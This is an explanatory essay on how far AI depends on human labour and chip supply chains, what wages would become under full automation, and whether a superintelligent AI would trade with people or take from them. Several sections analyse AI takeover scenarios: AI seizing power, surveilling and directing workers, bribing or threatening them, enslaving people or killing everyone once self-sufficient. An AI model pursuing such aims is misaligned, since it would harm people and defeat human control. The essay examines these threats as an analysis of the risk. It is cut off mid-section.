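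In other ways the oil states may exaggerate the danger. Most were poor or undemocratic when the money arrived, while the countries that lead in AI include rich democracies with established courts and elections, so Norway is a better guide to those democracies than Angola. A single government can also control its oil, whereas several companies in different countries are developing advanced AI. Oil became a political danger only after rulers took the profits from foreign companies, so a government that has to bargain with AI companies for its revenue may be less free than one that owns an oil field. But the owners of those companies could gain the kind of hold over the government that taxpayers once had.

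## What AI systems still need from people, and for how long

The shah of Iran depended on a few tens of thousands of oil workers. Today's AI systems depend on far more people, most of whom have never worked for an AI company. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current systems. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would like someone to map the whole production process and track how the number changes.

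### From the mine to the data centre

Chips start as quartz, a common mineral. Furnace workers turn it into silicon, chemical plants purify the silicon, and wafer makers melt it, draw out a large crystal and slice that into thin wafers. The melting requires crucibles made of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, both mining companies there stopped production. Chip-making continued, partly because manufacturers had stocks. Similarly, China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics. It banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, but suspended the ban eleven months later.

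The most advanced chips also require machines that print tiny patterns on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and their mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. ASML's engineers assemble and test each machine, take it apart for shipping, rebuild it in the customer's plant and help maintain it. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse the next year under American pressure, and ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China. Because buyers have no other supplier, the machines are a chokepoint, but only ASML and a few governments control it and gain leverage from it.

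A chip plant puts each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry the wafers between machines, so the staff mostly adjust settings, trace defects and repair equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory used beside AI processors.

Finished chips need a building and a power supply. Electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople build the data centres, and more than 6,000 people were working on a site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. Other workers run power stations and repair power lines. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. *AI in 2030*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI's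 growth could depart from its current path.

Data centres need constant repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software restarted the training almost every time with little human help, but technicians still have to replace failed parts. An AI system that could avoid failed chips but not replace them would slowly run out of working ones.

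AI companies could replace some of these people much more easily than others. A company short of electricians can raise its pay or build somewhere else, but a chip plant that loses ASML's engineers has no other source of their expertise.

### What it would take to do without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a test for when AI would no longer need people. An AI population would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using whatever chips, factories, power stations and robots were already in place.

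The AIs might begin by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect their equipment from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know today.

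AI that had all the necessary skills could still fail the test if people continued to build and maintain the power stations themselves. People therefore have some choice about how long AI depends on them, much as states choose some of their dependence on trading partners. Cotra doubts that people will prolong this dependence for long. She expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would add at most a couple of years.

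In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI's dependence on people can decline long before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra later suggested a scale for measuring this decline in any sector of the economy, based on how much output would fall if all the people were removed. The first milestone is *adequacy*, when machines can produce something without people, however little. At *parity*, losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output.

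The figures in this table are invented to show how the scale works. In each row, people and machines together produce 100.

| | Machines alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | 10 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 30 |
| Just past parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

The first row shows why machines' share of the work is a poor measure of dependence. Farmers would lose most of their harvest without machinery, which would itself produce nothing without farmers. People and machines can each be essential because each makes the other more productive.

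The last two columns show what each side would get without cooperating, which bargaining theory calls its fallback. Cooperation still yields a surplus of 25 to divide just past parity, but none at supremacy, because the machines do better by themselves.

Cotra applied the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chips and chipmaking machines to power stations. She thought AI was very close to adequacy in research. She expected it to get there within a couple of years, but would not have been completely shocked to learn that it already had. She expected parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within a year after that.

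She expected production to follow once companies had deployed AI in enough places and built enough robots. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in production, so her ten-year forecast gives an approximate date for that milestone. Supremacy in production would come later and require AI and robots to outperform people at almost any physical task. By then, she thought, AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

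### How much of AI research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's role in its own research. It rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task, but none was at AL5.

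Anthropic, which sells the AI, drew these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Outsiders cannot check the ratings, but the rise over six months is large enough that moderate errors would not erase it.

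Even if the ratings are accurate, they do not measure how much Anthropic depends on its researchers. Removing the people who supervise Claude could bring research close to a halt if they catch mistakes that would otherwise ruin a month of work, but it might change little if they mostly approve what Claude has already done. Anthropic would have to run research projects without people to find out, and no company has much reason to do that while people still help.

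Some evidence suggests that the remaining human work matters a great deal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, the people reviewing it became the constraint. Engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 days, 60 for writing code and 40 for reviewing it and deciding what to build, AI that wrote code instantly would still leave 40 days of work. The reviewers would matter more to the pace of research than before. But they would stay this important only until AI could review code as well as they can, and Anthropic would gain a lot from automating review because it was the constraint.

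### Ten years or fifty

Lee agrees with Cotra that within ten years AI might have the intelligence it needs to be self-sufficient. But he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never arrives.

He has written about robots and self-driving cars for years and has learned to expect delays. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but most places still do not have them. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but the company needed years to deal with the rest. Cotra expects faster progress because companies are trying to automate physical work and software at the same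 time, and because she expects AI to become much more intelligent.

They disagree first about robot bodies. Lee doubts that current robot hands can manipulate objects nearly as well as human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra thinks poor control is probably a bigger problem than poor hands. Evidence from 2026 gives each some support. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed to operate machines, can teach itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm. The best robot hands now match human dexterity but not human sensitivity, and they cannot find a single grain of sand by touch.

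Having a person operate the robot remotely can separate the two problems. If the person can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only autonomous control is missing. Some companies already use remote operators to help robots with difficult tasks. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines for them, such as by fitting bigger knobs.

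Durability could be harder to work around. A human body can work for decades and heal from cuts, while a robot might have to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. An AI civilisation that needed 10 million working robots would have to replace 1 million a year if each lasted ten years. If each lasted only one year, it would have to replace all 10 million every year, which would take more miners, parts and power.

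Chip plants depend on unwritten know-how. Lee thought that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's fabs. His reason was that thousands of people know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. TSMC's experience in Arizona gives him some support. The company postponed production there, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help. Other industries also rely on this kind of knowledge. The Chinese report 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes veterans in chemical plants who can tell what is happening from a machine's vibration or noise.

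Cotra replied that AI companies could train their systems on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, or that the systems could become good enough at learning to work things out by trial and error. Lee was not sure automation would be that profitable, because a fab without people might save on wages without making many more chips. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, and that automation would make it easier to build new plants.

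Some companies have started to buy workers' know-how. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to cover a worker's whole salary. The worker and the company both gain, but once a robot has learned the job, everyone who does it becomes easier to replace, including people who refused to wear the sensors. Workers could protect their position only by refusing together, as in a strike, which is hard to organize because most of them will never meet.

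The last disagreement is about how many small tasks would be left for people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. These tasks have to be done on site in places scattered around the world, whether at a mine in Chile or where someone must climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect cables. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions from the same broad training.

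She also thinks AI might bypass robots like these, because a superintelligent system could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks developing such different technology could take decades. There is little evidence to settle the question, which depends on how quickly a mind much better than any scientist's could make discoveries if it still had to wait for experiments.

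### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee and Cotra agree that the number and quality of humanoid robots are worth watching. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

Production of humanoid robots is rising quickly from a very low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a rival count of about 19,100. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported that the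 head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone. These three counts differ by too much for rounding to explain, so they may not cover the same machines.

Most of these robots do little useful work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data. The rival count puts over 70 per cent in industrial and commercial use. Both could be right if, for example, one treats renting out dancing robots as entertainment and the other treats it as commercial use. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports a stricter count by the International Federation of Robotics, of about 7,000 humanoids bought by companies and institutions for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of those were still not doing productive work, and carmakers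 were testing them in single digits or tens. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

A Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings for cars shows what the better robots can do. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids there ran for around 1,000 hours in a year and helped to produce more than 60,000 parts. They took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, who could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or roughly six weeks of work. The robots succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, which could still mean about a thousand failures over the year. According to the article, humanoids will need at least another eight years before they can assemble a car's wiring or do its welding and painting. Ordinary robot arms already weld and paint cars, which fits Lee's view that specialised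 machines will do most of the work.

Better robots could spread quickly, but at first people would have to build the machines that might replace them. Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Factories can already get plenty of cameras and batteries, but the world makes only enough precision gears, called reducers, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New plants would also take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. Making 10 million would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

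If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the world would make about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2033, six years after the breakthrough. That is faster than the ten to twenty years Lee allows for going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. On this path, an AI civilisation that needed 100 million robots could meet Cotra's ten-year date only if capable robots existed by about 2030. If it needed only a few million, capable robots could arrive a few years later. Robots that helped to build other robots would shorten the wait, but Denain and Rivière left them out of their estimates.

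So factories may be able to make enough robots in time, but the robots would have to improve much faster than results at the wheel-bearing plant suggest. A robotics founder in California told the Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble copies of itself was less than two years away, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Such a robot would still need a supply of finished motors, gears and chips.

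Robots may also have given China a chokepoint of its own. Its companies made at least 86 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count, while American companies such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts on security grounds. The ban may slow American companies that want to automate physical work and leave them needing human workers for longer.

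### People working under AI direction

AI could stop needing human expertise well before it stopped needing human physical labor. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI makes the important decisions, watches people through head-mounted cameras, and directs them through earpieces. The people would not need to understand chip-making, because the AI would tell them which part to pick up and where to put it. Lee hoped people would refuse to live that way, but he thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

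Cotra and Lee differed on how many people AI systems would need. Cotra wondered if a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because there are so many scattered tasks.

The number of people an AI needs matters because small groups are easier to control. An AI that needed 10 million people would have to keep much of an economy working and persuade or force a large population to cooperate, while one that needed a thousand could bribe or threaten them, or find volunteers. Cotra therefore considers this number more useful for judging the danger of a takeover than the date when AI needs no people at all.

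Even a large workforce would have limited leverage if each worker were replaceable. An AI could dismiss someone who only follows instructions from an earpiece as easily as the South African mining companies dismissed strikers in 1987. These workers would also struggle to organise a strike if the AI could see and hear everything they did at work.

An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to become self-sufficient first, or it would destroy itself by killing the people who kept it running. Seizing power would not require self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks AI could take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work.

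## What human work would be worth if AI could do every job

Once AI and robots could do all physical work too, the economy would no longer need people, but people might still have jobs. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could earn a good living even if AI were better than them at every task. He thought many of their jobs might look much like today's.

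### Why anyone would hire the worse worker

Smith's argument relies on comparative advantage, which a producer has when they give up the least to make something. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. The same tradeoff would apply to AI because the world will always have a limited amount of computing power.

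In one of Smith's examples, an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200, but the computing power for the AI's appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, even though its appointment is worth five times as much.

To see what each side gains, suppose that in an hour one unit of computing can make 1,000 reports or 100 meals, while a person can make one report or one meal.

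| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 reports |
| One person | 1 | 1 | 1 report |

If they trade at five reports a meal, the person cooks for an hour and gets five reports instead of the one she could have written. The owner of the computing power gives up five reports for a meal instead of the ten he would otherwise have given up. Any rate between one and ten reports a meal leaves both better off.

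Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so using it to cook would still mean giving something up. In the example, if computing became twice as good at writing reports, using it to cook a meal would mean giving up 20 reports, and the person could charge more. But progress could also hurt her if computing became ten times better at cooking and no better at writing. Using it to cook a meal would then mean giving up one report, the same as when she cooks, so there would be no gain from trade.

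Even when trade is worthwhile, the worker may earn little from it. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets most of the gains. For example, a person who earns slightly more than one report an hour still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

### When a worker costs more than she makes

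The example also leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run 0.02 units of computing, enough to produce 20 reports or two meals. She makes only one meal in that hour, and the computing could make the same meal and still produce ten reports. Whoever controls the land and energy therefore gains by switching them to computing, even if she works for no pay. They would gain from supporting her only if the same resources could run less than 0.01 units.

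The theory of comparative advantage shows how two producers should divide their work, but it assumes that both will be there to do it. This supports the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's objection, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold with strong AI.

Smith accepts this exception. People do not need chips to live, so a chip shortage limits AI without hurting them. But people and AI both need energy. If adding computing power took only energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where farm businesses take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

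He doubts that things will go that far. The cost of a new chip factory has historically doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing hard to expand. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay two years later, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

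The cost of chip factories is good evidence about the near future, but weaker evidence about a self-sufficient AI, which could eventually turn more energy and raw materials into more computing by itself. Smith's case for human jobs is therefore weakest when AI no longer needs people, unless a government protects the land and energy that people live on.

### A steady wage and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens to wages in the long run if computing can do all useful work and its supply keeps growing. He calls work *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. The rest is *supplementary* work (*accessory* in an earlier draft), which might include crafts, hospitality and literature.

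His main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people repaired power lines. As computing grew, the economy could produce more of everything else, but the number of repairs would stay the same and hold back growth. At some point it would become worthwhile to use some of the computing for repairs. Supplementary work does not hold back growth, so some of it may still be done only by people.

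Once computing does the bottleneck work, a worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing that could replace her. In the meals example, 0.01 units of computing can replace the cook. If those units could write ten reports instead, employers competing for cooks will pay her up to the value of ten reports an hour. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate their jobs.

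The next table shows what happens as computing grows, assuming one person works as a cook, computers make both goods, and one meal always trades for ten reports.

| Units of computing per worker | Her hourly wage, in reports | Total hourly output, valued in reports | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 100,010 | 0.01% |

Her wage never falls, but her share of income approaches zero. Wages could even rise for ever. In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, Restrepo finds that new knowledge makes both people and computing more productive, so wages grow with technology. Nearly all income still goes to the owners of computing.

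The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, in about eight years there would be enough computing to run one virtual worker for every living person.

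The wage determines how well people can live from their work, but labour's share of output is a better measure of their leverage. At ten reports an hour, an employer pays the cook what it would cost to replace her, so he loses nothing if she leaves. A strike by every worker would reduce output only by labour's share, which is 1 per cent in the second row and a hundredth of 1 per cent in the third. South Africa's miners could impose large losses on their employers even when they lost a strike, whereas workers in Restrepo's economy could be well paid and still unable to impose a significant loss. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in his imagined future, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

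The share also matters when people compete for something in limited supply, such as land. The cook's wage buys ten reports in every row of the table, but it may buy less land in each successive row because the owners of computing have more money to spend on land. A steady wage can therefore become too small to live on.

### How fast automation comes

Restrepo's model mainly describes where the economy ends up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how it gets there. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. It divides all work into small tasks and assumes that machines can do more of them each year.

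Automation can raise wages at first because it makes the economy more productive and the tasks left to people more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pulls wages down. Building more machines raises wages again, as long as people still do something the machines cannot.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can perform. When machines can do 80 tasks, there are 12.5 machines for each of those tasks and five workers for each of the other 20. Labour is scarce, so wages are high. When machines can do 95 tasks, there are about 10.5 machines for each, but 20 workers for each of the remaining five. Some of those workers would produce more by moving to automated tasks, where they earn only what a machine earns, and competition lowers all other wages to that level.

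Labour stops being scarce when machines can do about 91 of 100 tasks, even though people are still essential for the other nine. In a calculation with these proportions, Korinek and Suh found that wages rose until machines could do about 80 per cent of tasks and then fell by about 85 per cent.

They also simulated four paths over time.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
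| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the figures Korinek and Suh chose for their model, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level. This is compatible with Restrepo's result that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing at all, and the final wage in Korinek and Suh's model is also what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Neither result guarantees people today's wages, which they earn with the help of a great many machines.

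Trammell and Korinek caution that current economic data cannot show how high wages would be after full automation. They are much more confident that labour's share of income would fall.

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh calculated that a government trying to maximise wages would start slowing it around year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. Workers would be scarce only because of the government's limits on automation, and everyone who could profit from the lost output would have a growing reason to get those limits repealed.

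Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed resource that earned 10 per cent of income, wages peaked after about ten years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remained for people. Restrepo's guarantee also fails in this case, because people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals.

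These limits may be some way off. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today and that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 18 per cent a year, the long-run growth rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 50 years. Solar panels would compete with crops for land well before then.

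### What happened to horses

Horses lost their jobs to machines within a few decades. *You are not a horse*, by the economist Brian Albrecht, reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms.

Even as technology changed rapidly and railways replaced stagecoaches, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the work that railways had left to horses. Workers have also prospered through two centuries of new machines, but that could change once machines can do the remaining work, as it did for horses.

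Many horses could still pull a cart as well as ever, but according to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, the number of horses fell because an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. The same calculation applies to the cook whose land and energy could run more computing. Smith adds that feed itself became cheaper. Horses were expensive to keep because city land for stables and people's time had become more valuable in other uses.

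In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used the example of horses to warn of what machines might do to workers. His forecast seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent, but *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since. Employment data from 2026 do not show a general collapse. However, in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

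Albrecht objects to comparing people with horses partly because horses had basically one job. People can move to other work when a machine takes theirs. This has protected them so far and would continue to help during a gradual transition, but not once machines could do every job more cheaply.

Ownership is a more lasting difference. Horses belonged to the people who decided whether to feed them, while many people own homes, land or savings and can refuse to give them up. People can also vote. Leontief joked that horses with a vote might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress", according to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column. So people could survive losing their economic value, as horses could not, as long as property rights and elections still worked. Law and politics would have to provide those protections, since people's labour would by then give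 them very little leverage.

### Work that people want from other people

Horses eventually became more common again because people liked riding and keeping them, even though tractors were no worse than before. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put the number of horses at about ten million after some fifty years of growth. People might likewise go on paying for human work that machines could do just as well. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples.

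Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. His point is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker for sport, where spectators still watch people race even though cars are faster.

Laws could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If a country reserved enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising. But they cite earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs that gives two reasons these jobs might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting human judges rule on people's freedom. And robot priests might become so convincing that nobody could tell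 them from human ones.

People may keep inventing new jobs, as they always have, but machines with every human ability could do those jobs too. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly combine old abilities in new ways. Someone who writes instructions for AI, for example, has to decide what she wants, put it into words, read the result and judge whether to try again, and people could do all of that long before AI existed. Trammell and Korinek write that new tasks could still delay full automation by longer than lists of today's tasks suggest.

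### Would an AI pay for it?

Most demand for distinctly human work comes from other people. A barber and a therapist could exchange haircuts for therapy indefinitely, and an AI that wanted neither would lose nothing if they stopped. Such work could keep people busy and give them an income, but it gives them leverage only over someone who wants the service. The human owner of an AI company might want a human nanny or a seat at a concert, but an AI that controlled its own resources might not. Smith acknowledges that his argument assumes people will own the AI and receive its profits.

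Legal requirements have a similar weakness. If a contract needed a human judge's approval, an AI would need the judge only because courts and police could enforce this rule. It would stop needing the judge if it could safely ignore the courts and police.

Human oversight is a more promising case. Trammell and Korinek suggest that people might stay in demand as the final judges of what AI should value. If an AI's goal were to do what people would approve of, it could not replace their judgement with its own, however intelligent it became. But it would need their judgement only because its designers had succeeded in giving it that goal. It would also need their honest opinions more than their labour, and a small sample of people might be enough.

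An AI without that goal might still use people to catch its mistakes. A reader of Smith's essay suggested that human scientists would remain useful because brains work differently from AI and would not make all the same errors. But an AI could get much the same protection from a second AI with a different design, and would keep the scientists only if they cost less.

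## Whether a far stronger AI would trade with people or take from them

An AI far stronger than people might not have to pay them for their work. It could take what they produced, or force them to produce more. Bandits, kings and slave owners have faced the same choice between paying and taking, and economists have models of when such people hold back.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. They mean that ants have nothing worth buying, and that anyone could simply take what they wanted from them. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong about ants, which could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, drive other insects off crops, or look for leaks behind walls. Nobody can take these services by force, since killing a colony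 yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

Ants would also be cheap to hire. Grace estimated that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and guessed that $5 would be enough to attract them away from foraging. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Grace estimated from the time one species takes to strip a carcass that a million ants could carry off 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria.

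In her view, the deal fails because people cannot describe the job to the ants or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a crude message would help both sides if ants understood from it that leaving a house would earn them a plate of honey and that staying would get them killed. People and AI can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading.

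But communication does not always lead to trade. People communicate well enough with dogs and horses to train them, yet they own these animals instead of hiring them, and breed the ones that obey. Ants' services are also valuable partly because nobody can build a cheap machine the size of an ant. A much better inventor might find it cheaper to build a machine for the job than to hire ants.

Grace accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She thinks AI could reach that point well after it becomes very powerful, so people would still have a range of niche uses for a while.

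### An AI that wants zinc

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) modelled whether a superintelligent AI would trade with people or steal from them. The AI in his model cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson worked out what the AI would do as people lost, one by one, their ways of restraining it.

He started with a government that can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and the government punishes it. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 50 by tolerating a theft and 30 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 70 by punishing it, the AI steals,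 although it cares just as little about people when it buys the zinc.

Now suppose that no government can punish the AI, but an equally strong rival controls the territory next door and people can move there. People in the AI's territory mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year. If the AI takes all of it, many of them leave, and it collects only 20 tonnes a year from then on. If it takes 60 tonnes a year, they have enough left to stay. Compared with taking 60 tonnes, taking everything gains the AI 40 tonnes this year but loses it 40 tonnes in every later year.

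The AI's choice depends on its patience, which Thompson measured with a discount factor, δ. A tonne of zinc next year is worth δ tonnes today, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each year by taking part, and s what it can still collect each year after taking everything. The AI takes only part if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

With these figures, δ × 80 must be at least 40, so the AI holds back if δ is 0.5 or more.

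This protection requires the rival AIs to compete for people. AIs that were losing people could instead agree to stop them from leaving, much as Russia's poorer landowners got the state to bar peasants from leaving.

If one AI rules everywhere, people have no escape, but the AI still loses by taking everything, because people who expect to lose whatever they mine will mine less. The condition stays the same, but s is now what the AI can take from people who have stopped trying. Thompson took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. A bandit who is passing through may as well take everything, but one who settles down and collects every year does better by leaving people enough to go on producing. Thompson adds that such an AI might promise a fixed tax, because people who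 trusted the promise would mine more.

An AI in either of these positions takes less than it could, but it never pays for what it takes. Thompson ranks buying zinc as its worst option, worse even than taking what it could from people it had already robbed. He reasons in the same way that an AI that enslaved people might give them food, healthcare and education to keep them productive. He claims only that the AI's self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. Self-interest did not stop Russian landowners from taking much of their serfs' labour.

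### Paying before the zinc exists

An AI's long-term interest does not protect people if it has only one chance to take from them. This might happen if many AIs were contending for the same territory and none expected to hold it for long. For this case, Thompson adapted the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People first choose whether to mine a large amount of zinc or only enough for their own use. If they mine a large amount, the AI steals it. If they mine only what they need, the AI has almost nothing to steal, but it can pay them in advance to mine more.

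Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs as follows:

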